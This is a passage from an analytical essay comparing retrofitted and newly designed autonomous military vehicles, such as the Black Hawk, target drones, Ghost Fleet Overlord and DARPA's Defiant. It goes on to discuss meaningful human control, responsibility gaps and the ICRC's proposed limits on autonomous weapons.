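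The reuse rule also takes effect late in a project. It exempts software funded from research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Experimenters can therefore write new code without first looking for existing code, and have to justify that choice only when a service wants to acquire or use the software.

### The layers of a retrofit

A crewed vehicle depends on its crew for tasks its designers never had to automate, such as watching the vehicle's surroundings. To make it autonomous, engineers add or adapt five layers.

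1. **Sensors** find other traffic, obstacles and the vehicle's own position. On a crewed ship, the lookout's eyes do part of this work, so a conversion may need extra cameras or radars.
2. **A planning computer** combines the sensor data with the mission orders and works out what the vehicle should do next.
3. **A control interface** turns that plan into movements of the rudder, throttle or wing surfaces.
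4. **A data link** carries orders to the vehicle and reports back from it.
5. **An override** lets a person, aboard or at a distance, take control away from the computer.

Shield AI's conversion of the BQM-177A, a fast target drone, shows how companies divide the work. Shield AI supplied the planning software and led a team that installed the onboard computer, the communications and the operator's interface. Kratos, which makes the drone, updated the drone's control laws, the software that turns a general command into continuous adjustments in flight. CTSi built the screens an operator uses to plan and direct the mission.

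Suppose an operator orders such a drone to patrol a stretch of sky. The planning computer calculates that the drone has to turn west and climb to 500 metres. The control laws convert this into small movements of the control surfaces, many times a second, and keep the drone within the speeds and loads its airframe can bear. Meanwhile, the link reports the drone's position. If the operator takes over halfway through the turn, the interface must switch from the planner's commands to the operator's without a gap. Shield AI tested this handoff the first time its software flew the drone.

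On an old platform, the control interface can require the most rebuilding. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, and planning software can send similar signals. If the stick works through rods and hydraulics, engineers must first install motors or a cockpit robot to move the controls. According to Airframer's *Sikorsky advances Black Hawk autonomy with UH-60MX delivery* (2026), the helicopter that Sikorsky converted is the Army's first Black Hawk with full fly-by-wire controls, and the same autonomy is planned for the A, L and M models. The Army flies those models in large numbers, and they will need more rebuilding than the test aircraft did, so the test aircraft's cost and time figures would probably understate what the fleet needs.

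Ships present another difficulty, because sailors spend much of a voyage looking after machinery. For its two converted supply ships, the Navy had designers automate the ships' systems and make them more reliable, as well as install sensors and steering software. Leidos did similar work on the Seahawk. The more of this work a conversion requires, the closer its cost comes to that of a new design.

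None of these layers has to involve a weapon. If the vehicle is armed, the planning computer, which already receives the sensor data and sets the vehicle's course, can also select targets. A software update could add this function without any outwardly visible change to the vehicle. Whether a person still selects the target depends on what the interface requires the operator to do.

### What converted platforms have done so far

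In all the main cases, the software steered the vehicle. The developers have not reported that it chose a target for a weapon in any of them, although three involved reacting to another craft.

| Platform | Dates | What the software did | Its part in choosing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy patrol boats with the CARACaS kit | 2014 | Escorted a ship and closed in on an intruding boat | Sailors kept the decision to fire |
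| Two commercial supply ships (Ghost Fleet Overlord) | 2019–2022 | Sailed long ocean passages | None |
| Black Hawk helicopter | 2022–2026 | Flew whole missions, including the landing | None |
| BQM-177A target drone | August and December 2025 | Flew manoeuvres, then defended patrol areas | Responded to simulated aircraft |
| Airbus DT25 target drone, Norway | 2025 | Followed a real aircraft | Tracked it, with no report of a weapon |
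| MQ-20 jet drone | September 2026 | Carried out a plan that people had written | None reported |

CARACaS is the clearest example of autonomy added to equipment that a service already had. It is a kit of sensors and software that engineers can install on ordinary small boats. It was developed from a NASA system for controlling Mars rovers. In August 2014, the Office of Naval Research tested it on the James River in Virginia with up to 13 boats, some autonomous and some under remote control. Navy crews knew the boats well and could still steer them by hand, as the case for building on existing systems assumes.

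The Navy did not start with that familiarity in Ghost Fleet Overlord. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office began the programme in 2018 and converted two fast commercial supply vessels. Naval News' *Ghost Fleet Overlord Test Vessels Continue to Accelerate U.S. Navy’s USV Programs* (2020) reports that one of them completed two four-day passages with more than 181 hours of autonomous operation. It covered over 3,200 nautical miles at an average of nearly 18 knots, a normal speed for a working ship. In autumn 2020 the first vessel, the 59-metre *Ranger*, sailed from Alabama to California through the Panama Canal. The chief of naval operations told reporters that it had few reliability problems on the way, according to USNI News' *Pentagon ‘Ghost Fleet’ Ship Makes Record-Breaking Trip from Mobile to California* (2020).

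Sailors in a centre ashore commanded the second vessel, *Nomad*, on a similar voyage of 4,421 nautical miles in 2021. According to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021), it was in autonomous mode for 98% of the distance. People steered the other 2%, or about 90 nautical miles. Around half of that was probably the Panama Canal, which is about 44 nautical miles long and which both ships went through in manual mode. The 98% figure is impressive for the open sea, but it leaves out the narrowest and busiest water on the route.

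Together, the two ships had covered 28,982 nautical miles in autonomous mode and carried various payloads in fleet exercises by March 2022, when the Strategic Capabilities Office handed them to the Navy. The Navy's announcement does not include the number of times someone had to take over from the software, which would be a better measure of the software's limits than the mileage.

A Black Hawk first flew with nobody aboard in 2022. DARPA (2026) reports that the software showed it could handle an entire mission, from pre-flight checks to landing, and respond to simulated failures. The Army received its own experimental aircraft on 19 March 2026 and will test it on supply missions in contested conditions, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA’s Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026). Army researchers will also use it for experiments, add sensors for particular missions,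 and fly it with reduced crews and with no crew. In April, Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) reported that two Black Hawks had flown side by side under full autonomy. These flights tested the software's ability to fly the aircraft, and the planned trials will add carrying cargo.

The BQM-177A has gone furthest towards combat behaviour. The Navy normally uses this drone to imitate an anti-ship cruise missile in crew training. On 5 August 2025, two of them flew with Hivemind aboard at the Point Mugu range in California. One demonstrated the new control laws and the other further autonomous behaviours. The Navy and Shield AI announced the test in September.

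In a second test on 11 December, two of the drones joined an exercise that mixed real and simulated aircraft. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), a virtual F/A-18 fighter led the mission and ordered the drones to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter them, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking".

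NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, does not say whether the lead aircraft had to pick out each intruder before the drones reacted. No weapon was involved, but with armed drones the answer would determine whether US policy counts them as semi-autonomous or autonomous. This is because an order to defend an area against whatever enters it leaves target selection to the software unless the operator approves each target.

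The Norwegian test raises the same issue with a real aircraft. Engineers installed Hivemind on the DT25, a target drone made by Airbus, within three months, and at Andøya the drone followed a live aircraft acting as the enemy. Shield AI reported that it did so even in "degraded" conditions. The Aviationist likens the flight to a mission against hostile drones, in which the software would identify, track and respond to a threat. But following an aircraft already designated as the enemy is much easier than finding an enemy among airliners and friendly jets. The three-month installation supports the claim that retrofits are quick, at least for a small drone that already flies without a crew.

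The software had less freedom in the most recent test. In September 2026, Navy staff at Point Mugu wrote a plan specifying what the aircraft should do and when, sent it to an MQ-20 Avenger standing in for future combat aircraft, and watched the drone carry it out (Ceder, 2026). The test was meant to connect the tools people already use to plan missions with the software that flies them, which directly applies the fifth premise. People did the planning in this test, but the same type of drone has also practised air-to-air engagements with Hivemind.

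These cases are good evidence that engineers can make many existing vehicles steer themselves, sometimes within months. They are weaker evidence for the claim about cost, because the announcements include no comparison with a new design. Nearly all the announcements come from the programmes and companies concerned, which have more reason to publicise successful flights than to list faults. The Navy has also had accidents in tests of drone boats.

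### A ladder of evidence

The premises so far make retrofitting look convenient, but the argument becomes much stronger if supporters treat it as a way of testing, in which each increase in autonomy has to wait for evidence from the one before. Jay Dryer, the director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, described Overlord as part of the Navy's philosophy of "build a little, test a little, and learn a lot". Kaushal and colleagues similarly describe human-machine teams as stepping stones towards greater autonomy, because such teams let a force test the machines, the interfaces and its own ability to use them responsibly.

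For an armed vessel, the steps might be these:

1. The crew steers. The software runs alongside, and engineers compare its proposals with what the crew did.
2. The software steers with a crew aboard that can take over.
3. The software steers with nobody aboard and a supervisor at a distance.
4. The software finds and tracks possible targets, and an operator selects which to attack.
5. The software selects targets itself within narrow limits, such as incoming missiles, while a person can stop it.

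Existing programmes have completed the early stages of such a progression. The Navy checked the BQM-177A's control laws and basic behaviours in August 2025 before giving two drones a joint mission in December. Overlord's second phase used the same ships as the first but added military command systems and harder exercises. Avicola would also limit what the early vessels carry, because an enemy might board an uncrewed ship. The Navy could accept losing surveillance equipment that way, but perhaps not missiles.

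The ladder works only if the evidence from one step is relevant to the task in the next. Evidence from the second step largely applies to the third, since the software steers in both. In the fourth step, the task changes from handling a vessel to identifying other vessels. Overlord's 28,982 miles are evidence about steering, and sailing more miles won't show how often the software would mistake a fishing boat for a warship.

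The later steps would take a lot of evidence. If the software misidentifies each contact with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* encounters without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 encounters. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error, and more if errors occur. The encounters also have to resemble those the vessel will meet in service, because 3,000 meetings with the same few boats on a test range would show very little about how the software would perform in a crowded strait.

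Testers must decide before each trial which results would allow the next step and which would rule it out. If they decide afterwards, almost any trial can pass as a success. They must also record failures and takeovers as carefully as miles travelled, because failures show the system's limits.

An organisation that punishes failure will find this hard. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who leads the US submarine force, told the same conference as Avicola that the Navy needed 30 tries to recover an underwater drone into a submarine. Junior staff worry about getting into trouble for failures, he said, and leaders sometimes have to tell them that the learning is worth the risk. Avicola, by contrast, thought that if an autonomous ship broke down and a destroyer had to leave its mission to tow it home, the Navy would not buy another for decades. Programme managers who believe that have a strong reason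 to choose easy tests.

The ladder also takes time, which puts it in tension with the first premise. Much of the appeal of retrofitting is that it delivers autonomy soon, and the 2025 acquisition strategy rewards equipment that arrives quickly, even with some requirements unmet. Waiting for thousands of realistic encounters before the software may pick out targets would use up much of the time saved. Supporters can accept that delay and still have a good argument, because the lower steps are useful in themselves. A supply ship that steers itself is worth having even if it never carries a weapon. But someone then needs the authority to keep a platform on its present step for years, or to move it back down after a bad result, so that platforms don't advance on schedule regardless of how they perform.

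## The case for designing autonomous systems from scratch

A retrofit starts with a machine designed around people, and most of that design remains after the people leave. A crewed ship needs cabins, a galley, fresh water, ventilation, passageways and a bridge. Fitting these in requires a larger hull, which needs bigger engines and more fuel, and those take up still more space. Removing the crew later frees some cabins for equipment, but the hull stays as wide and heavy as before.

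The machinery also depends on the crew. A filter that needs cleaning every few days is no trouble with sailors aboard, but it could end an uncrewed voyage.

Old software constrains new software through its interfaces, the fixed formats in which programs exchange data. Suppose a ship's data link carries a track's position, course, speed and identity. A new program can also estimate how certain the identification is, but the message format has no field for that estimate. Engineers must leave it out, put it in a field meant for something else, or change the format and every program that reads it.

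Advocates of clean-sheet design think that these costs outweigh the familiarity that a retrofit preserves. Their best evidence on hardware is a single ship.

### A ship with no room for people

*Defiant* comes from DARPA's No Manning Required Ship programme, or NOMARS, which Greg Avicola manages. The ship's designers made no provision for people aboard at sea, even during refuelling. According to Naval Technology, DARPA awarded seven study contracts in October 2020. In August 2022 it chose a design by a team led by the contractor Serco. The team had used software to generate and compare many possible vessels.

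The resulting ship weighs 240 tonnes empty, can carry up to 60 tonnes of payload and has a range of 7,000 nautical miles. In DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, Avicola says the hull is only as wide as its largest piece of hardware requires. DARPA also kept the hull simple enough for yards that normally work on yachts and tugs. It hopes that leaving out people will make such ships smaller, cheaper, more efficient in the water and harder for a boarding party to tamper with. The log gives no costs, so the saving is unconfirmed.

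Removing the crew also removes the people who make repairs, which is why reliability is called the "new hardest problem" in the log. A Serco engineer told Naval News that the programme was aiming for 90% reliability over a year at sea (*Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*). If that means a 90% chance of completing the year without a mission-ending breakdown, the target is very demanding. When such breakdowns occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−t/T), where *T* is the average time between them. For a 90% chance of lasting one year, *T* must be about 9.5 years.

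The trials in September 2025 tested some of the programme's aims much better than others.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Ocean passages with nobody aboard | Over 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to California in five days, then another 1,000 |
| Refuelling with nobody aboard | The crew of another vessel passed a line, connected the probe and pumped water instead of fuel |
| Entering and leaving harbour | Several successful dockings and departures using the autonomy system |
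| Top speed of 20 knots | Close to 20 knots |
| Up to a year at sea | Back in port within a month, with a stop of about a week on the way |
| 90% reliability over a year | No figure in DARPA's log |

The refuelling test matters most to the argument for designing from scratch, because on other ships the receiving ship's sailors handle the lines and hoses. But the short passages are weak evidence of endurance. By the same formula, a ship that broke down once a month on average would still have an 85% chance of completing a five-day passage without a breakdown. Even a faultless 90-day voyage would not settle how reliable a ship is, because one that averaged a breakdown a year would have a 78% chance of achieving it.

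The programme has also run late. In December 2024 DARPA expected *Defiant* to leave in spring 2025 on a demonstration lasting several months. The ship set out in September and returned at the end of the month. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability, and in late March 2026 it was in final acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery software.

More changes are coming to the clean-sheet ship, which is already being retrofitted little more than a year after its first voyage. In May, the company Hyliion won a contract to test a new type of generator on the ship. *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a press release from the boat builder Arc that Seapower published in November, announced that Arc would supply an electrical system that can recover from faults by itself and will let operators start high-voltage equipment remotely, which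 used to require a technician. The ship's endurance is up to 90 days according to Arc, but up to a year according to DARPA's log.

Testers also have to skip the stage in which a crew stands by to take over *Defiant*, because the ship has nowhere for a crew to live or work. They must either send it out empty or rely on how the software has performed in other vessels. Army Recognition reports that DARPA intends to hand the ship to the Navy's office for uncrewed vessels after the long demonstration.

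### Ships to be used up

Wirtz (2025), who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School, makes an economic argument for removing crews in *Get the People Off the Boat*, an essay the Naval Review reprinted from the US journal *Proceedings*. He objects even to "optionally manned" vessels, which carry people only some of the time. A ship that may have people aboard has to be safer, sturdier and easier to maintain, so it costs more. The Navy can then afford fewer of them, and commanders with few ships are reluctant to risk any.

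Wirtz wants autonomous vessels that do one job each and last perhaps five to seven years, and he would spend on weapons before protection. Once such a vessel had fired its missiles, a commander could send it forward as a decoy, which nobody would do with a destroyer. He thinks $1.2 billion, the price of one frigate, could buy 30 or more vessels armed with ten anti-ship missiles each. That is at most $40 million per vessel, but he gives no costing, and the rest of his argument depends on the price staying low.

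Long distances will raise the cost of uncrewed vessels. According to Shephard, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, told a conference in Venice in October 2026 that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves in Ukraine, but challenged his audience to try the same across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At the average speed of *Defiant*'s first passage, that voyage would take about 23 days. Wirtz accepts that vessels for the Pacific will have to be fairly large and expensive.

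Wirtz and DARPA both want ships without crews, but their designs differ somewhat. Wirtz sees little sense in putting spare machinery on a vessel that the Navy expects to lose. *Defiant* needs it because a ship that breaks down halfway across an ocean is no use, even as a decoy. The NOMARS target implies 9.5 years between breakdowns, which is longer than the service life Wirtz recommends.

Wirtz also points out that most of the larger "autonomous" vessels on order are based on designs for crewed ships and could still carry a small crew. If so, a vessel designed from scratch, like *Defiant*, remains an exception.

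### Should crewed and uncrewed forces fight together?

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, one of the two authors who want forces to adapt their tactics to their machines, extends the argument from single ships to the groups they sail in. Fabey (2026) reported his findings for the defence publisher Janes in August, in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*. Clark said combining crewed and uncrewed forces makes both worse. He said the Navy's experiments had mostly used uncrewed systems to support crewed units, as remote sensors, decoys or extra missile stores.

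Clark's main example is stealth. An attack submarine stays hidden only if the uncrewed craft with it is just as hard to detect. A craft with that stealth and enough range to avoid drawing attention will be expensive and complex, so the Navy could afford few of them and would hesitate to risk one. The argument is good for submarines and stealth fighters but hardly applies to a carrier group, which is hard to hide anyway. Clark acknowledged that a medium uncrewed vessel could usefully carry extra missiles for such a group.

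The full analysis came out on 3 November as *Righting the Ship*, by Clark, Byrd and Patt. It is based on wargames the institute ran between 2024 and 2026, according to Janes' *Wargames underscore value of hedge or tailored forces touted by CNO*. The games were set in 2035–40. In one scenario, China blockaded Taiwan while Russia threatened NATO members in Europe, and in another, US forces fought Iranian forces around the Red Sea. Serving US and allied military personnel, government officials and industry experts took part.

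The games explored "hedge" or "tailored" forces, which are specialised groups for unlikely but very dangerous situations that would overstretch the ordinary fleet. The Hudson Institute's *Counter-C5ISR Tailored Forces Wargame* (2026) is an invitation to a half-day game about disrupting an enemy's communications and surveillance in the western Pacific. Hudson planned the game for 30 July on behalf of a Navy research centre.

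Clark's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* (December 2025) found that uncrewed missile vessels worked best in Hudson's wargames and modelling when they carried 16 to 32 weapons each. Larger vessels were easier to find, struggled to fire all their weapons before coming under attack, and were valuable enough for an enemy to spend several salvos on. Smaller ones often couldn't defeat a defended target alone, so they had to coordinate their attacks, which is difficult when communications are poor. Wirtz's vessels, with ten missiles each, would be among the smaller ones.

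Wargames are useful for finding such trade-offs because players quickly discover where a plan depends on a radio link or a full magazine. The games can't show that an uncrewed vessel of 2035 will be as cheap or reliable as the organisers assume, or how often its software will misidentify a ship. Hudson was also testing its own idea. A February 2026 US Navy summary of the hedge strategy is marked "Derived from Clark and Patt", so the Navy's enthusiasm is not independent support.

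Even Caudle, who promotes hedge forces, said in October 2026 that he did not yet expect uncrewed systems to make the fleet fully hybrid. He said the concepts for deploying them were still too fragile, according to Defense Daily's *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet*.

Clark's proposal would also keep people in command. He wants small crewed warships, called corvettes, to lead the hedge forces, and people to maintain and protect the machines between missions. An officer on a corvette who directs 20 uncrewed vessels is still part of a human-machine team, though one with more machines per person than a destroyer with a single uncrewed escort.

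### Software that began as a map

In a CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande apply the clean-sheet argument to the software that coordinates a force. Their model is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. It combines reports from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that listen for aircraft, sensors that detect radio emissions, allied intelligence and civilians who send sightings through a chatbot. Ukrainian units use it to see the battlefield, stream and analyse video, tell friend from foe and keep drones out of one another's way.

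Delta's developers connected these modern sources first. They added connections to older military systems, such as the NATO data link Link 16 and a Polish artillery system, only after Delta was working. Bondar and Mande think this order is far easier than starting with an old system and fitting new sensors to it.

Ukraine fields about 400 types of drone. Engineers would have to build 79,800 connections (400 × 399 / 2) to link every type directly to every other, but only 400 to link them all through a common layer. The format of that layer limits what information all 400 types can exchange. If engineers take the format from an old data link, every new drone has to fit it, whereas a format designed for the drones requires translators only for the old systems.

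According to Bondar and Mande, American work mostly starts from older systems instead. The Pentagon wants the Maven Smart System to be the common backbone, but its makers did not build it to plan missions or coordinate thousands of drones. The Navy, the Air Force and the Army each have a separate project, and drone manufacturers add control software that works only with their own products. In May 2026 the Army brought companies together at Fort Carson for a sprint to connect their systems. Bondar and Mande regard this as a patch on a fragmented structure.

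They want the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to build a common, government-owned layer that works with any manufacturer's drones. The group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon has requested about $54 billion for its 2027 budget. They think the group could retire old systems that the services would protect, because it belongs to no single service.

Delta's own history complicates this argument. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and developers added one application after another as the war required. Nobody designed the present system from scratch. The developers were free to start without building on an older system, but after that they worked much as supporters of retrofitting recommend, adding to something soldiers already used. Ten years on, Delta is itself a fielded system, and new functions will have to fit its existing interfaces.

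Bondar and Mande also attribute Delta's success to its origins in the needs of frontline units, whereas American programmes start from grand concepts at the top. This difference could matter more than the order in which the developers connected the sensors. One of their own examples suggests this, since the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme started afresh only in July 2025 and, they argue, still repeated the top-down approach.

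The United States also cannot copy Ukraine's starting point, as the two authors admit. It has a large fleet of ships and aircraft that will be in service for decades, and its allies use the same older links. New software that did not work with those links at first would leave much of the force unconnected for a while.

### How long a new design takes

The most common objection to new designs is that they take years. NOMARS took more than four years from the first contracts to the completed ship, which was still in acceptance trials a year later.

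The Navy now hopes to move faster. Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs* reports that Christopher Miller, who manages the Navy's robotic systems, promised to deliver 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels by the end of 2028. He compared this with the six to eight years it takes to build one destroyer. The comparison leaves out how much less the smaller vessels carry, but it shows why a navy short of ships would want them.

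Development is fast partly because companies reuse existing technology. In *Prototype Warfare*, Richards describes how the Navy picked designs from seven companies for sea trials that began in summer 2026. Each vessel must be able to carry up to 25 tonnes of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about 2.4 metres. *Defiant* can carry more than twice that load but is too slow to qualify. The Navy asked for technology that already exists and left the companies to bear much of the development risk. Several of the competitors rely on autonomy software adapted from earlier uncrewed vessels, so even a newly designed vessel may run older code.

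A new design also has no service record. *Defiant*'s two passages in 2025 covered about 2,100 nautical miles, roughly a fourteenth of what the converted Ghost Fleet Overlord ships covered in autonomous mode. A new design can build a record only through use, and some smaller craft have begun to do so in war. Matthew Shortal of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit described two operations with the Corsair, an uncrewed boat made by Saronic, in testimony covered by Military Times' *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says* (2026). One Corsair rescued two Army pilots whose helicopter had gone down in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. Later, three others packed with explosives attacked Iran's naval base at Bandar Abbas.

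Those attacks show that the boats could reach a defended port. Like the Overlord voyages, the attacks are mainly evidence about navigation, because Shortal did not say how the boats found their targets, and an operator can select a fixed installation in advance.

### Retrofits as a bridge

The two camps have common ground. Before *Defiant* was finished, DARPA tested its refuelling equipment on *Ranger*, one of the converted Overlord ships, with another uncrewed vessel supplying the water. The designers also kept the procedure close to the Navy's normal one so supply-ship crews would have less to learn. Avicola, who would keep today's destroyers in command, takes no position on what future vessels should look like, according to Defense One.

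Clark also favors reusing existing systems. He proposes that the Navy buy an existing corvette design with few changes and automate the ships enough to serve as remote missile launchers in wartime, as it automated the fast transport *Apalachicola*. An earlier Hudson Institute study also relied on existing systems. It used a simulation in which a mostly uncrewed force would slow an invasion of Taiwan, giving existing submarines, bombers and missile launchers more targets.

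The failure of the Constellation frigate shows how hard it can be to choose between old and new designs. The Navy based it on a European frigate and expected to pay less than $800 million per ship, but by late 2025 the estimate had reached at least $1.4 billion, largely because the Navy kept revising the design. The Navy ended the programme with two ships under construction. Clark's lesson is to leave a proven design alone. Wirtz drew the opposite lesson in *The Surface Navy in an AI World* (September 2026), calling for a frigate that the Navy would design from the start to work with artificial intelligence and large uncrewed vessels. The Constellation was a heavily modified version of an existing ship, so its failure is consistent with both lessons.

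Britain is attempting something close to Wirtz's plan. The Royal Navy wants new crewed command ships, at about £200 million each, to lead groups of smaller and often uncrewed vessels. *Can Britannia rule the waves again?*, an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times, calls this a huge, risky bet on largely unproven technology and puts the further cost at perhaps £32 billion by 2035.

Many people on both sides could therefore accept retrofits as a temporary way to improve software and give crews experience while engineers develop better hulls. They would still disagree about when to stop retrofitting. A successful retrofit makes an old platform more useful, which gives its owners a reason to keep it and to spend the next budget on upgrading it again. Shortal said he had seen reports that 96% of the Navy's money goes to crewed systems and 4% to uncrewed ones, and that the split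 barely changes, whatever admirals say in meetings. The Navy's own plan shows more change, with requests for 63 uncrewed vessels and 122 crewed ships over five years. Shortal wants the Navy to "start killing manned programs", but he did not say which ones.

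## The case for settling human control first

An automatic gun that misidentifies a fishing crew as attackers puts them in the same danger whether it is mounted on a forty-year-old destroyer or a new uncrewed ship. People who hold the third view therefore consider the choice between retrofitting old platforms and designing new ones less important than the human role in an attack. Besides Human Rights Watch, they include UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. All three want a treaty to settle the human role first.

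The demand is narrower than it may sound. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons much as US policy does, and autonomy in navigation does not meet the definition. The proposed treaty would therefore not cover the voyages of *Defiant* and the Ghost Fleet ships, or an armed vessel whose operator picks every target. The new limits would start at the last step on the ladder of evidence described earlier, where software selects targets itself.

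The ICRC wants rules soon because it expects the ways militaries develop and use these weapons to become hard to reverse. It cites two precedents: states banned certain exploding bullets in 1868, and later blinding lasers, before either weapon was common. The comparison is imperfect because ships have carried automatic guns since the 1980s, so a treaty would have to decide which existing weapons are acceptable as well as prevent new ones.

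### What counts as meaningful control

Campaigners and many governments call what they want *meaningful human control*: people keep enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take from two earlier reviews four conditions that most versions share:

1. Operators have the training and information to understand the weapon and the situation.
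2. They can change its settings, switch it off or stop a particular attack, and they have enough time to do so.
3. Good design and extensive testing make the weapon predictable and reliable.
4. People are accountable for it at every stage, from design to disposal.

An uncrewed vessel that defends itself is a useful test of these conditions. Suppose one sails 40 km ahead of a carrier group, armed with a gun like Phalanx for use against missiles and small boats. A supervisor on a destroyer monitors the vessel by radio link and can stop the gun.

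Against a supersonic missile, the supervisor would have about 4 seconds, like a Phalanx crew, so any real control again comes from deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic. A boat doing 40 knots takes almost three minutes to cover the gun's 3.6 km range. That gives the supervisor time to radio the boat, look at it through a camera and decide whether to fire, although experiments would have to show how well supervisors use those minutes. The usual justification for automatic fire is speed, which is therefore a poor reason to let the gun choose which boats to attack.

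A lost radio link is a better reason to settle human control first. If an enemy jams the link, the supervisor can no longer stop any attack, and the second condition fails for both missiles and boats. But if the designers make the gun stop firing whenever the link is lost, the enemy can disarm the vessel with just a jammer.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the gun sinks a fishing boat at night and kills four people. The officer who switched it to automatic followed approved procedures. The testers had tried the software on thousands of boats without seeing this error, and the programmers had met their specification. None of them chose the fishing boat as a target, and nobody can sensibly punish the software.

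Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. They reason that people deserve blame only for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't directly choose its victims, so it could kill people unlawfully without anyone being fairly to blame. Wood notes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) that some writers compare such weapons to child soldiers, who can also kill without bearing full responsibility. Wood rejects the comparison, partly because it implies that the weapons are far more unpredictable than any lawful weapon could be.

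Hepworth and colleagues reply that the gap is an illusion. They argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because a hierarchy of people makes the decisions up to the weapon's deployment. They are right that a navy can always name the officer who activated the gun, but this does not show that the officer deserves the blame.

Navies hold captains responsible for collisions that happen while they are asleep. This seems fair because a captain accepts the command, trains the watch and can order the ship to slow down before going to bed. An officer in charge of an automatic gun is in a similar position only if they knew how it tends to fail and were free to leave it off. Formally assigning responsibility to an operator doesn't make up for their lack of understanding or power.

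The argument also proves less than some of its supporters want. Ordinary missiles malfunction too, and sometimes kill people through faults nobody could have foreseen. The worry is serious where an autonomous weapon's mistakes would be frequent or hard to predict, as with autonomous boats in a crowded strait, but much weaker for a well-understood gun that fires only at missiles.

### Ban some, restrict the rest

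In its paper, the ICRC argues from the existing law of war and leaves out accountability. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgments and cannot delegate them to a machine.

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. The weapon compares its sensor readings with a general *target profile*, such as the shape, speed and heat of a type of vehicle, and attacks whatever matches. The commander must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

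That task quickly gets harder as time passes. If a gun reaches *r* kilometres and its vessel sails *d* kilometres in a straight line, the gun can hit an area of πr² + 2rd square kilometres. With a reach of 3.6 km and a speed of 15 knots, that is about 110 square kilometres in 20 minutes and about 4,800 in a day. A commander may know all the traffic in the smaller area but is unlikely to know it all in the larger one, where boats will also come and go during the day.

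Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. According to the 2026 paper, a weapon could become this unpredictable if, for example, its software keeps changing through machine learning after activation. The second is weapons designed or used to target people. All other autonomous weapons would face limits, which affect the same gun differently on a crewed ship and on the uncrewed vessel.

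| Proposed limit | Gun on a crewed warship | Gun on the uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that are military by nature | Missiles qualify, but many small boats do not | The same |
| Short duration, small area, limited scale | The crew can switch to automatic only when it expects an attack | Someone has to do this remotely, or write the limits into the software |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Often achievable on the open sea | Depends on the route, since nobody aboard can check |
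| Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | Sailors can cut off the gun by hand | Depends on the link, so the gun must deactivate itself if the link fails |

The ban on targeting people would probably not stop the gun from firing at boats, because its target profile would describe a boat, not a person. The first limit in the table restricts the gun more. A warship is military by nature, whereas a fishing boat becomes a lawful target only because of how its crew uses it, for example to lay mines. The ICRC thinks such cases depend on clues and context that a general profile captures badly.

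### Why both sides cite ship defences

Close-in guns such as Phalanx already meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, at least in their automatic modes, but the ICRC's proposal could still permit them. Almost every side in the debate can therefore use them as an example.

Supporters of new autonomy cite the guns' long and largely uncontroversial service. They can argue that anyone who accepts these guns can't object to machines selecting targets in principle. Critics point to the restrictions on the guns' use. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Many of the weapons stay in one place. The ICRC presents this as evidence that limits are workable, though it doesn't think current practice answers every concern.

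The two sides disagree about whether reliable machinery or the restrictions made the guns tolerable. Better software could justify using autonomous weapons in more places if the machinery was the reason, but it would not be enough if the restrictions were.

Mines support the critics' case, because reliability alone didn't make them acceptable. The ICRC counts them as simple autonomous weapons, since they explode in response to a person or vehicle without anyone choosing the victim. A mine can work exactly as designed and still kill a child, and many states gave up anti-personnel mines for that reason. A defender of autonomy could answer that software might learn to tell a child from a soldier, which a mine can't do. That would weaken the objection if true, but the evidence would have to come from streets and crowded straits, not from guns firing at missiles.

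### Judgment, command or handling

Three rival accounts are meant to keep people responsible without requiring them to supervise every attack. In all three, the most important human decision comes before the attack, much as it does when an Aegis crew writes its doctrine statements.

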